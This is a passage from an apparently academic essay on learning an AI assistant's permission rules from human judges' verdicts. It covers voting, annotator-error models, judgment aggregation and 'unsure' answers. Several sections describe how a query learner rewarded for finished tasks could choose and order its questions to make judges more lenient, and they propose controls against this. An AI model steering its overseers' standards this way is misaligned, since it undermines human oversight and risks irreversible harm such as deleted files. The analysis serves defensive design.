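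These AIs gave people arguments, advice or approval, whereas a query learner may only ask questions. It would come closer to giving advice if it showed its guess alongside each trace. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in community conversations, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions significantly changed which labels people chose and made them more confident. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its measured performance went up. A learner that asks "I think cdd is permitted. Do you agree?" could therefore appear to understand the judge better than it does.

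### Effects of the questions alone

There is less evidence about questions that contain no advice, and their effects are generally smaller. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), some people answered a language model's questions about their preferences, while others described them in writing. Both groups then answered the same test questions, and the share who said "yes" did not differ between the groups. This is reassuring, but changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out, and the model's task was to learn people's preferences, not to obtain a particular answer.

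Question order has had mixed effects in surveys. In *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), asking one question first moved the answers to another by about half a scale point, mainly by changing how important people found each question. It had little effect on the answer they considered ideal. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated the importance of various qualities of AI replies. The order of the items moved the ratings by at most 1.4 points, with no clear overall effect.

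In a rough comparison using the footbridge dilemma, changing the order moved the share giving one answer by 4 points in the study that Demaree-Cotton cites, while ChatGPT's reasoned advice moved opinion by 43 points. Order made a larger difference, 22 points, in the story about the car seller. The 30-point gap in the invented example is therefore on the large side. But the learner gains four jobs for each judge it turns from strict to lenient, so even a 5-point gap would gain it 0.2 jobs in ten on average, and it could find that gap over thousands of training sessions.

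Designers can also word a question for its effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a search for questions that would make people's comparisons fit the assumptions of a learning algorithm. The candidates included "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to make people judge the quality of decisions, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to make them judge immediate results. The people who chose these questions knew what they were for. None of the experiments described here both rewarded a program for a particular moral verdict and let it choose the questions, so the danger in the invented example is plausible but untested.

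### Controls on the questions

Telling judges that they are dealing with an AI probably won't help much. ChatGPT's advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew where it came from. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people talked to a chatbot that took their side in a personal dispute. Some saw a warning about this, which changed how they saw the chatbot but didn't reduce its influence.

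Fixing the questions and their order in advance prevents the learner from steering the judge's standard. The questions can still affect that standard, because a judge who always sees the lost files first will always be stricter. The learner also can no longer choose each question based on the last answer. With a perfectly reliable judge, it would need 63 questions instead of six to find a deletion limit between 0 and 63.

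When the order of the cases is random, some judges see the lost files first and others see the impatient users first. In the invented example, if the two orders are equally common, 55% of verdicts forbid cdd, and the learner cannot change that figure. But the designers must choose the cases before randomising their order. Otherwise the learner could fill the list with impatient users, and reordering it would not correct the imbalance.

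Designers can also separate the program that chooses questions from the one that benefits from the answers. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) describes a system that chooses each question to improve its estimate of what people prefer, without regard to finishing a task. This removes the incentive to make judges lenient, but a program rewarded for predicting their answers may still make them more predictable. It would be safer to score the program on how well it predicts the verdicts of people who answered a standard series of questions. Designers would also need to avoid selecting the question-choosing program that leads to the most finished tasks, because that would bring the incentive back.

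A judge's verdicts on a few traces, including cdd, could be recorded before the learner starts, so that later changes in her standard are visible. If she later permits a trace she first forbade, the record shows when she changed and what she had seen by then. But the early questions may also commit her to answers she hadn't thought through, so it would be better to ask only some of the judges.

The most direct way to check whether the learner's questions changed the standard is to ask judges who have not seen them. If 70% of these new judges forbid cdd but only 40% of the judges the learner questioned do, a study would need about 42 people in each group to detect the difference four times out of five, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. To detect a difference between 55% and 50%, it would need nearly 1,600 people in each group. Any study of ordinary size could therefore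 miss small amounts of steering.

Fresh judges also let the learner keep choosing its questions adaptively. It can use its regular judges to find the traces that separate the remaining rules, then send those traces to fresh judges for the deciding verdicts. It must send all of them, or it could avoid cdd just as the agent on the grid avoided asking its parents.

### Room to change one's mind

These controls could also block legitimate reflection. Suppose a judge learns from a trace that deleted files cannot be recovered, and she starts to forbid cdd. A fresh judge who hasn't seen that trace may still permit it. If the learner always follows the fresh judge or the earlier record, it will ignore what the first judge learned. Carroll and colleagues have the same worry about objectives that lock in an early standard or accept only the changes that would have happened without the AI.

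A change in a judge's standard may not be an error, so the controls can flag it for review without reversing it. The reviewers could tell the fresh judges the fact about unrecoverable files in plain words, without the learner's series of questions. If these judges also start to forbid cdd, the fact probably explains the change. If they don't, the first judge may have responded to the sequence of questions. She could then consider the lost files and the impatient users together, ask for any information she wants, and decide again.

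Asking the judge for a reason would not be enough to show that a change in her standard is legitimate. In the footbridge experiment, advice without reasons moved people as much as advice with reasons, and people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. Agreement among fresh judges isn't conclusive either, because one vivid story about a lost archive could sway all of them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical model can describe manipulation or welcome help, depending on the situation it is taken to represent. The learner therefore can't decide by formula which changes are legitimate, and people have to make part of that judgment themselves.

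The review can at least be stricter about changes that benefit the learner. If the learner is rewarded for finishing jobs, a new prohibition could take effect immediately, while a new permission would wait until fresh judges had considered it. This would delay some good changes, and users might have to confirm a second deletion for another week, but that is usually better than deleting files that nobody can recover. For an assistant whose delays do serious harm, such as one that passes on urgent medical messages, reviewers would have to check new prohibitions as carefully as new permissions.

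## Repeating questions and combining answers

The simplest protection against a wrong verdict is to collect several verdicts on each trace and follow the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first of what are now called jury theorems in 1785, showing when this works. Each verdict has to be more likely right than wrong, and the verdicts have to be independent, so that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the number of verdicts grows. There also has to be a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption behind these results.

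### How many answers are enough

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $\eta$, which is less than one half, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the share of wrong answers among $n$ exceeds $\eta$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The majority can be wrong only if that share reaches one half, so we set $t = \tfrac12 - \eta$. To keep the chance of a wrong majority below $\delta$, it is then enough to collect

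$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\left(\tfrac12 - \eta\right)^2}$$

answers. The table uses $\delta = 0.001$. Since the inequality is cautious, the third column gives the number of answers that a direct calculation requires. In the last column, the learner stops as soon as one verdict is far enough ahead of the other.

| Error rate $\eta$ | Answers by the formula | Answers actually needed | Average if the learner stops early |
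|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 21 | 8 |
| 0.45 | about 1,400 | about 950 | about 350 |

At an error rate of 0.2, the learner can stop when one verdict leads by five answers. The number of answers needed rises steeply as the judge gets closer to guessing, because it is inversely proportional to the square of her margin over chance. A judge with an error rate of 0.45 has a sixth of the margin of a judge with a rate of 0.2, so by the formula, the learner needs 36 times as many answers.

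When a judge is fairly reliable, voting is very effective with only a few answers per question. An elimination learner that asks 16 questions of a judge with a 5% error rate keeps the target rule only 44% of the time. If it collects five answers to each question and follows the majority, which takes 80 answers in total, it keeps the target 98% of the time.

### Asking one judge many times

These numbers depend on the error rate for each trace, which can't be worked out from a judge's overall error rate. Suppose two judges both give wrong verdicts 20% of the time. One has a 20% chance of a lapse on every trace. The other misunderstood part of the policy, so she is always wrong on 20% of traces and always right on the rest. If the learner asks each question 39 times, the first judge's majority verdicts are almost always right. The second judge's are still wrong on 20% of traces, and all 39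 of her answers agree on each one.

Taking the majority of repeated answers makes an error more likely if a judge is usually but not always wrong about a trace. Suppose she holds rule A, which forbids cdd, but a misleading description leads her to permit it 60% of the time. The majority of 39 answers is then wrong with probability 0.9.

The repeat-and-vote methods that researchers use when learning automata from machines face the same limit.

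### Filtering false alarms

A learner can also combine warnings informally by looking for ones that recur. Gallego tested this with EPO-Safe, a system in which a language model plans moves through a small grid. After each step, the model gets one bit of feedback, a warning or no warning. In each of three rounds, it makes three attempts, then reviews what happened and rewrites its safety rules in plain English. It carries only these rules into the next round.

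When Gallego added false alarms to harmless steps, he told the model that warnings might occasionally be noisy, but not how often. The 15% average drop with false alarms on half of all harmless steps combines very different results from five tasks:

- In two tasks, where the danger was pressing an off-switch button or picking up a harmful item, false alarms made no difference at any rate.
- In a task about pushing boxes into corners, the score fell by 19% once false alarms reached 10%.
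- In a task where a supervisor was present only half the time, the score fell by 59% once they reached 20%.
- In a boat race, where the agent had to go clockwise, the score fell from 20 to −10 with false alarms on only 5% of steps. It recovered at higher rates.

The average at 50% noise therefore overstates robustness to noise. If the other four tasks were unaffected at 5%, as these results suggest, the average at that rate was about 0.70 of the noise-free score, compared with 0.85 at 50%. Gallego suggests that the model overreacted to each false alarm when there were few, but learned that warnings were unreliable when there were many. This is plausible, because three races of 20 steps would produce only about three false alarms at 5%.

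Chance is another possible explanation, because Gallego ran each task only a few times. The scores he reports under noise for the box-pushing and supervisor tasks, 35 and 17, match the worst runs of those tasks in his main experiment, which had no false alarms.

The noise was also unusually easy to handle. A real danger always triggered a warning, so a single pass without one proved that a step was safe. Even with false alarms half the time, a harmless step would draw a warning in all three attempts only one time in eight. The model's own rule, which required warnings in at least two attempts, would do worse, misclassifying half of the harmless steps that the model repeated in all three.

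Gallego didn't test missed dangers, which he expects to be more harmful than false alarms. This seems right, because if the monitor missed half of all dangers at random, a dangerous step tried three times would have a 7 in 8 chance of passing at least once without a warning. A single pass would then be weak evidence that a step is safe. Human reviewers do miss violations, and unlike this simulated monitor, they may miss the same ones every time.

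### Asking more judges

A learner can ask 39 judges once each instead of asking one judge 39 times. If one of the 39 misunderstood the policy, the others can outvote her. But judges who had the same training and read the same description of a trace tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. If the variance of one judge's error is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $n$ judges is

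$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average is therefore as variable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, 39 judges carry the information of about eight independent ones, and no panel can be worth more than $1/\rho = 10$. Doubling the panel to 78 adds less than one effective judge. Halving the correlation to 0.05 adds about five, so varying the wording and the order of questions between judges may be a better use of money than recruiting more of them.

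Even treating correlated judges as a smaller panel of independent ones can overstate how well the majority will do. For example, if one trace in ten has a misleading description, and judges get those traces wrong about 58% of the time and the others about 16% of the time, the overall error rate is 20% and the correlation between judges' errors is 0.1. A majority of 39 of these judges is wrong on about 8% of traces, while a majority of nine independent judges with the same overall error rate would be wrong on only 2%. As the panel grows, its error rate rises toward 10%, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on every misleading trace.

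Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain where the independence assumption usually fails. The assumption requires that no shared cause come between the truth and the votes, but in most courtrooms and many expert panels, the jurors share the same evidence. A larger jury therefore gives a better estimate of what the evidence suggests, even when the evidence is misleading. For a query learner, the evidence is the trace shown on the judge's screen. If the log omits that the user approved the second deletion by phone, adding more judges will not reveal the approval.

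It may be hard to remove this dependence without making the judges less competent. In a working paper with the same title as their chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. For instance, training judges on the same policy document should make each of them more accurate, but it also passes any mistake in the document on to all of them.

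### Measurements of shared errors

Researchers have measured this dependence most thoroughly in panels of language models, which some developers use in place of human judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

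The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the judges had been independent. On the same measure, Kohli reports values between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on three sets of questions, so people's errors seem to overlap less than the models' but are still not independent.

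Two other studies suggest that small changes to the judges don't help much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5 votes, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the errors they shared. These numbers shouldn't be applied to a human panel, because people differ in ways that models trained on similar text may not. A designer can measure the correlation between a panel's errors by having its members judge the same traces, if the right verdicts are known.

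### Estimating each judge's error rates

The judges' error rates are often unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers had recorded the same facts and the true answer was unavailable. Their model estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together.

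For verdicts, the model has one number for the share of traces that are really forbidden, $\mu$, and two for each judge. These are the chance that she forbids a trace that is forbidden and the chance that she forbids one that is permitted. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that the computer alternates between. In practice, a calculation might go like this:

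1. Start with the majority verdict on each trace as a provisional truth.
2. Count how often each judge departs from it, separately for forbidden and permitted traces.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability that each trace is forbidden, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.
4. Go back to step 2, using the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

Step 3 multiplies the evidence from the individual verdicts $v_j$:

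$$\frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{verdicts})}{P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{verdicts})} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \prod_j \frac{P(v_j \mid \text{forbidden})}{P(v_j \mid \text{permitted})}$$

Take one judge who catches 90% of violations and two who catch 50%. All three wrongly forbid 5% of permitted traces, and half of all traces are forbidden. If the vigilant judge forbids cdd and the other two permit it, the odds are

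$$\frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.50}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 5$$

so cdd is forbidden with probability 0.83, although the majority permits it. The model discounts the two permissive verdicts because these judges permit half of all violations anyway.

One can estimate judges' error rates without knowing the correct verdicts. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which gives seven independent frequencies for the model's seven unknowns. Two judges give only three frequencies for five unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that three or more judges suffice if their verdicts carry some information and are independent given the correct verdict. One must also assume that judges mostly distinguish violations from permitted traces correctly, because the frequencies would be the same if every judge swapped the two labels. Even then, the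 calculation can settle on an answer that isn't the best available.

When the assumptions hold, the method clearly improves on counting votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with known true labels. When none of the twelve simulated annotators was adversarial, the Dawid–Skene model recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the labels than a majority vote. The advantage was larger when two of the twelve were adversarial, and reached 8.7 to 10.8 points when the annotators' error rates also depended on the true class.

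Torrance (1994) found that when some observers' errors depend on each other, models of this kind underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate those of the independent observers. For example, if two judges learned the policy from the same confused supervisor and a third read it herself, the first two would agree with each other, so the model would treat their shared mistake as correct and overestimate the third judge's error rate. In Kohli's panel of language models, the Dawid–Skene model and votes weighted by accuracy made up at most 11% of the shortfall from what independent judges would have achieved.

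### A minority standard that looks like incompetence

The model also assumes that each trace has one true label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how researchers handle disagreement between annotators, points out that this assumption treats disagreement as noise around that label. Some extensions attribute disagreement to difficult traces as well as unreliable judges, but they still assume one true label per trace.

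Suppose seven judges hold rule A and three hold rule B, and all ten apply their rules perfectly to 100 traces. Both rules forbid 40 of the traces and permit another 40. A forbids the remaining 20 and B permits them. The model fits the verdicts best with A as the truth, which implies that the three judges who hold B miss a third of all violations. If seven judges held B instead, the best fit would have B as the truth, and the holders of A would appear to wrongly forbid a third of permitted traces. A judge who holds A would therefore be rated perfect in the first case and too strict in the second, despite giving the same verdicts in both.

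Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found something similar in the DICES safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Although the raters often disagreed, the model gave a single label more than 99% probability for 98% of the conversations in the smaller part of the collection and 92% in the larger part. It estimated that raters recognised unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli interprets this as the model treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

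The data don't prove that reading, because the raters may have been bad at recognising safe conversations. Kohli acknowledges that the comparison used the raters' split as its reference, so it shows that the model discards the split but not that the split was right. As with the judge who checks only the first deletion, the verdicts alone can't settle this, so someone would have to talk to the raters in the minority.

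### When the majority has a coherent rule

If judges hold different standards, a vote doesn't estimate a hidden truth. It selects a standard, and the result depends on who is on the panel. For three judges who hold rules A, B and C, the votes are:

| Trace | Holder of A | Holder of B | Holder of C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| cd | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
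| cdd | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| cdcd | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

The majority agrees with rule A on every trace here, and would on any other. A forbids everything that B forbids, and C forbids everything that A forbids. So when A forbids a trace, the holder of C casts a second vote to forbid it, and when A permits a trace, the holder of B casts a second vote to permit it.

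List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves a general version of this. If the judges can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no, the majority agrees with the judge in the middle. Suppose seven judges would allow 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 deletions after each confirmation. The majority would set the limit at two, even if the most lenient judge raised hers to 1,000. A panel with an even number of judges has two in the middle and reaches no verdict on questions where those two disagree, as happens with cdd in a team split equally between A and B.

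A learner can therefore work with a divided panel as long as its members differ only in how strict they are. The verdicts it receives fit a single rule, which at least one judge holds. However, the holder of A decides every verdict here only because of which rules her colleagues hold. If a second holder of B replaced the holder of C, the majority rule would become B.

### When the majority contradicts itself

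Judges often differ about several things at once. Suppose three judges agree that an assistant may send any message unless it both contains private data and goes to an unauthorised recipient. They consider a trace in which the assistant sends a customer's delivery address to a courier's subcontractor.

| | Private data? | Unauthorised recipient? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
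| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities find that the message contained private data, that the recipient was unauthorised and that sending it was allowed. Together, these findings contradict the rule that all three judges accept. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It came to attention through courts, where one majority of judges can find that there was a valid contract and another that the defendant broke it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

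The dilemma is serious for a learner that requires one consistent rule. Suppose it has four candidate rules, which forbid a message if it has private data, if it has an unauthorised recipient, if it has either, or if it has both. All four forbid this message, so the verdict "permitted" eliminates them all, including the rule that the judges share. If "everything is permitted" is also a candidate, it is the only one left. Nobody made a mistake, so asking again won't help, and 300 judges divided in the same proportions would give the same result.

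Asking only for the final verdict removes the contradiction within a single trace, but the verdicts on different traces may still fit none of the candidate rules. Suppose one judge forbids deleting client files, another forbids deletions at night and a third forbids deleting more than ten files at once. The majority forbids any deletion with at least two of these features, which is a coherent rule that none of the judges holds. A learner with three candidate rules, each mentioning only one feature, would eliminate all three candidates after three questions.

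### Ways out of the dilemma

Changing how votes are counted can't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all people alike and treats all questions alike. A group must give up at least one of these requirements, and List and Pettit describe the options.

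Discussing the questions may lead a group's members to differ along a single dimension, as the holders of A, B and C do, but this is not guaranteed, and discussion may also make their errors more alike. The group can instead let one person decide. This restores the single judge that query learning assumes, but it gives up the protection against individual errors that comes from combining several people's answers.

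It can also settle some questions first and derive the rest. The message is forbidden if the panel votes on whether the data is private and whether the recipient was authorised, then applies the shared rule, but permitted if the panel votes only on the conclusion. A learner that gains from permissive verdicts would therefore have a reason to ask only about the conclusion. When people agree on the parts of a rule, voting on those parts seems better, because the verdicts fit the rule and the learner can check some of them against records. For example, an access list can show whether the subcontractor was authorised, without a vote. But people don't always agree on which questions come first. A judge who is sure that the message was harmless may take that as a reason to doubt that a delivery address is private.

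Finally, the panel can give an answer only when agreement is very strong. With $k$ yes-or-no questions, accepting only answers that more than $(k-1)/k$ of the judges support guarantees consistency, because at least one judge must agree with all the accepted answers. With three questions and three judges, this requires unanimity, so the panel would reach no conclusion about the message. A learner that asked 39 judges 16 questions would need at least 37 of them to agree on each, which is unlikely for the traces that separate reasonable rules.

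### Choosing the jury openly

The result depends on who votes, and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes this choice explicit. The person building the classifier decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. From data that many people have labelled, the system learns to predict how each of them would judge a new case. It fills the seats at random from those who qualify and collects their predicted verdicts. It repeats this many times with different jurors and combines the results into one outcome.

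For the deletion assistant, suppose 80% of system administrators and 30% of office staff forbid cdd. On a jury with six seats for each group, an average of 55% would favour forbidding it. With three administrators and nine members of staff, the average falls to 42.5%, so the typical verdict changes. An ordinary majority vote also gives each group a weight, but that weight depends on who happened to sign up as an annotator.

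Jury learning shows who made the decision and on whose behalf, which is an advantage when the disagreement is about standards. But it doesn't determine how to allocate the jury seats. Group characteristics can also be a poor guide to opinions, so it helps that the system predicts each individual's judgments instead of treating all administrators alike. Those predictions can still be wrong in ways that a juror would notice, especially on unusual traces, which are the ones a query learner asks about. A jury that decides case by case can also produce verdicts that fit no single rule, as a panel of real judges can.

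Later research has largely gone in the same direction. *Beyond Consensus* describes a shift from inferring one true label to modelling the annotators, either by treating each person's verdicts as a separate task or by learning a numerical profile of each person. Such models can keep the disagreement in their output, where a learner can represent it as probabilities. But when an assistant must either delete the second file or leave it alone, someone still has to decide how many predicted objections should stop it.

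## Letting judges answer "unsure"

A majority vote gives a judge's guess the same weight as her settled opinion. Letting her answer "unsure" keeps the guess out of the record. Suppose the learner has ruled out rule C and asks about cdd to decide between rules A and B. If the judge has to guess, an elimination learner permanently deletes A when she says "permitted" and B when she says "forbidden". If she answers "unsure", it keeps both rules.

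The drawback is that the learner uses up a question without learning anything about which rule is right. It can't easily ask a different one, because A and B differ only on traces where one deletion follows another without a new confirmation, and the judge may be unsure about all of those.

Abstention helps most when the judge declines the traces she would have got wrong. Suppose she would be wrong about 13% of the traces the learner chooses, as in the earlier example based on the kidney study. Suppose also that she declines one trace in five, and the learner keeps asking until it has six answers.

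| Error rate if she had guessed on the traces she declines | Error rate on the traces she answers | Chance the target survives six answers |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 74% |
| 13% | 13% | 43% |
| 0% | 16% | 35% |

In the last row, all the judge's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that she feels sure about. She answers "unsure" only on traces she would have judged correctly, and the learner ends up worse off than if she had answered everything.

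### Reasons for being unsure

A judge might say "unsure" about cdd for several reasons, and the learner should respond differently to each.

| Reason | What she might be thinking | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | "Can the user get the file back?" | Find out, add it to the trace and ask again |
| Borderline case | "It's only slightly more than they agreed to" | Record it as borderline |
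| Conflicting principles | "Get consent, but don't pester people" | Ask someone with authority which matters more |
| No standard yet | "I've never thought about second deletions" | Show her a balanced set of cases and give her time |
| Reluctance | "I don't want the blame if this goes wrong" | Ask another judge, or remove the threat of blame |

*Randomly Fallible Teachers*, by Angluin and Slonim, gives an example of a teacher who lacks the facts to answer. The teacher is helping a program find verbs and comes across the sentence "Tom is running back for his school football team." Whether "running" is a verb depends on whether Tom is on his way back or plays a position called running back. Repeating the question won't help, because the teacher needs another fact about Tom to decide.

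A single "unsure" button doesn't record these differences, so it would make sense to also ask the judge for a reason. Her reason may be wrong, since people can give reasons for choices they never made. But if she says she needs a missing fact, the learner can easily check this by supplying the fact and seeing whether she then answers.

### Gaps that fall at random

Most of the formal models ignore why a judge is unsure and treat every "unsure" as a missing answer. In Angluin and Slonim's 1994 model, a biased coin flip decides, once for each case, whether the judge can answer. With probability $p$ she says "I don't know" every time the learner asks about that case. Otherwise she answers correctly.

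They studied rules that forbid certain combinations of features, such as private data together with an unauthorised recipient. Under these rules, adding a feature never makes a forbidden message acceptable. Logicians call such rules monotone formulas in disjunctive normal form (monotone DNF).

The learner starts from a forbidden message and removes features to find out which ones matter. Suppose the message has private data, an unauthorised recipient, an attachment and a late sending time. The judge is unsure whether the message would still be forbidden without the attachment, or if it were sent earlier in the day. The learner then removes both features at once. If the judge forbids this simpler message, neither feature was needed, and the two messages she was unsure about must be forbidden as well.

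This works because a forbidden message with several unnecessary features has many simpler versions that are also forbidden. If it has more than $d$ unnecessary features, at least $2^{d+1}-2$ forbidden versions are within $d$ removals. The chance that the judge is unsure about all of them is at most

$$p^{\,2^{d+1}-2}$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is one in four for $d = 1$, one in 64 for $d = 2$ and one in 16,384 for $d = 3$. Angluin and Slonim prove that even when half the answers are missing, the expected number of queries grows only in proportion to $mn^2$, where $m$ is the number of forbidden combinations and $n$ the number of features.

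Angluin and Slonim needed two assumptions that fit a human judge badly. The first is that equivalence queries always get correct answers. They defend it by imagining a learner that predicts each case as it comes up and then sees the truth. That works for some tasks, but the learner can't tell from a lost file whether the second deletion was forbidden. The second assumption is that "unsure" answers occur at random. They suggest that a real teacher might be less certain near the border of a concept, which would be harder to analyse. A query learner asks mostly about cases near that border, so the "unsure" answers would probably cluster, with no answered cases nearby to help fill them in.

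### Omissions compared with errors

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) replaces the coin with an adversary who picks the worst possible traces, up to a fixed limit. On those traces, one kind of judge says "I don't know" and another gives the wrong answer. Both kinds give the same answer if asked again.

A learner that can handle wrong answers can also handle omissions, because it can replace each "unsure" with an arbitrary yes or no. Omissions can be much easier to handle than wrong answers. In one construction, applied here to 20 actions, exactly four actions are forbidden, along with one extra item unique to that set of four.

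- If the judge is unsure about at most four actions, the learner asks about all 20 and is left with at most $2^4 = 16$ ways to fill the gaps. It can try each with an equivalence query, for a total of 36 questions.
- If the judge wrongly permits all four forbidden actions, she gives the same 20 answers whichever four they are. The learner may have to try the 4,845 possible sets almost one at a time.

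Their bounds for monotone DNF also show the difference. With $n = 20$ features, $m = 5$ forbidden combinations and ten omissions, their method needs at most 300 membership queries and six equivalence queries. With $\ell = 10$ errors instead, the bound on membership queries is proportional to $mn^2 + \ell n^3$, which is 82,000 before multiplying by a constant. These bounds are for particular methods, so a better method for errors might narrow the gap.

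Even a few omissions can force the learner to ask many more questions if they affect the ones that narrow the search. In a manual with 16 chapters of 13 actions each, where only one action is forbidden, four answers identify the chapter and 12 more find the action. If the judge is unsure about the four questions that identify the chapter, the learner may need 207 questions instead of 16. Angluin and colleagues prove that each omission can roughly double the number of questions needed, but can't increase it by much more than that.

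Most of these results rely on correct answers to equivalence queries. With them, a learner can find the right automaton even when some membership answers are wrong. It runs L* until a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, then restarts with the counterexamples it has collected. It restarts at most once for each wrong answer. People are poor at answering equivalence queries, so a result that uses only membership queries may be more useful here. It applies when the rule forbids a single combination of features, and the learner then needs at most $n\ell + n + 1$ queries, where $n$ is the number of features and $\ell$ is now the number of omissions. For 20 features and five omissions, that is 121 questions.

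That last result uses a weaker definition of success, in which the learned rule may classify the traces the judge declined either way. The rationale is that if a person can't tell whether a blurred digit is a 5 or a 7, the program's answer doesn't matter. This is sensible for blurred digits, but for cdd the classification determines whether the assistant deletes someone's file.

### Any rule that fits the clear cases

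If the learner may either forbid or permit the traces the judge is unsure about, it only has to find a rule that forbids everything she clearly forbids and permits everything she clearly permits. An automaton that does this is called a separating automaton.

Suppose the judge gives a clear verdict whenever A and B agree and answers "unsure" whenever they differ. The smallest automata that fit her clear verdicts have three states, and A and B are the only two of that size. A learner that looks for the smallest automaton could therefore return either one. If it returns B, nothing in B will show that she was unsure about cdd.

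In some applications, it helps to let the learner fill the gaps either way. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) describes an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs that cause the crash needs 20 states, because it must also track things like logging in and out. If the learner may classify invalid inputs either way, it finds a much smaller automaton that describes only the bug. This is harmless because nobody can carry out an invalid input. An assistant can easily carry out cdd, however, so classifying it either way could do harm.

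Frazier, Goldman and colleagues (1994), in *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher*, give the learner a different goal. It must reproduce all three of the teacher's answers, including "I don't know". The teacher must be consistent, so she can't be unsure about a case that her other answers settle. One can think of her as holding several rules and saying "I don't know" when they disagree.

A judge who holds both A and B in this way needs an automaton with five states:

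1. No confirmation so far.
2. A confirmation that the assistant hasn't used.
3. A confirmation that it has used once.
4. Unsure, after a second deletion on one confirmation.
5. Forbidden, after a deletion with no earlier confirmation.

This is two more states than A or B has alone, but the assistant can now recognise when it is about to do something the judge couldn't decide on. Frazier and colleagues show that monotone DNF formulas, among other kinds of rule, can still be learned despite such gaps. Some kinds become much harder to learn. For example, sets of if-then rules known as Horn clauses become as hard to learn as unrestricted DNF formulas.

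For prohibitions, learning the gaps seems the better goal, because someone can still decide later how the assistant should treat them. But the consistency condition may be too strict for people, because a tired judge could forbid a message and then say "unsure" about the same message with another forbidden feature added.

### Why the smallest rule is hard to find

L* finds the states of an automaton by grouping rows of verdicts that match. This stops working when "unsure" answers leave gaps, because two rows can each match a third without matching each other. For example, if three rows each have one verdict, "permitted", "unsure" and "forbidden", the "unsure" row could be grouped with either of the others, but those two can't be grouped together. Each choice affects which groups remain possible elsewhere, and a table with 30 gaps has over a billion ways to fill them.

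Laumen and colleagues note that deciding whether a separating automaton with $k$ states exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size. Researchers therefore use solvers, programs that search efficiently for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

*Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers* (Grinchtein and Leucker, 2006) combines Angluin's questions with a solver that fills in missing answers. If the teacher answers everything, the method is as efficient as L*. Its fastest version was about 440 times faster than an earlier program on one test machine, but about 50% slower on another.

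Moeller, Wiener and colleagues (2023), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher*, also adapted L* and used a solver. When no way of filling the table works, their learner creates several larger tables and tries each in turn. Learning slows quickly as the automata grow. In seminar slides of the same title, Laumen (2025) gives average learning times of 0.12 seconds for automata with five states and about 1,500 seconds for those with 11. The average number of tables rose from about nine to 933.

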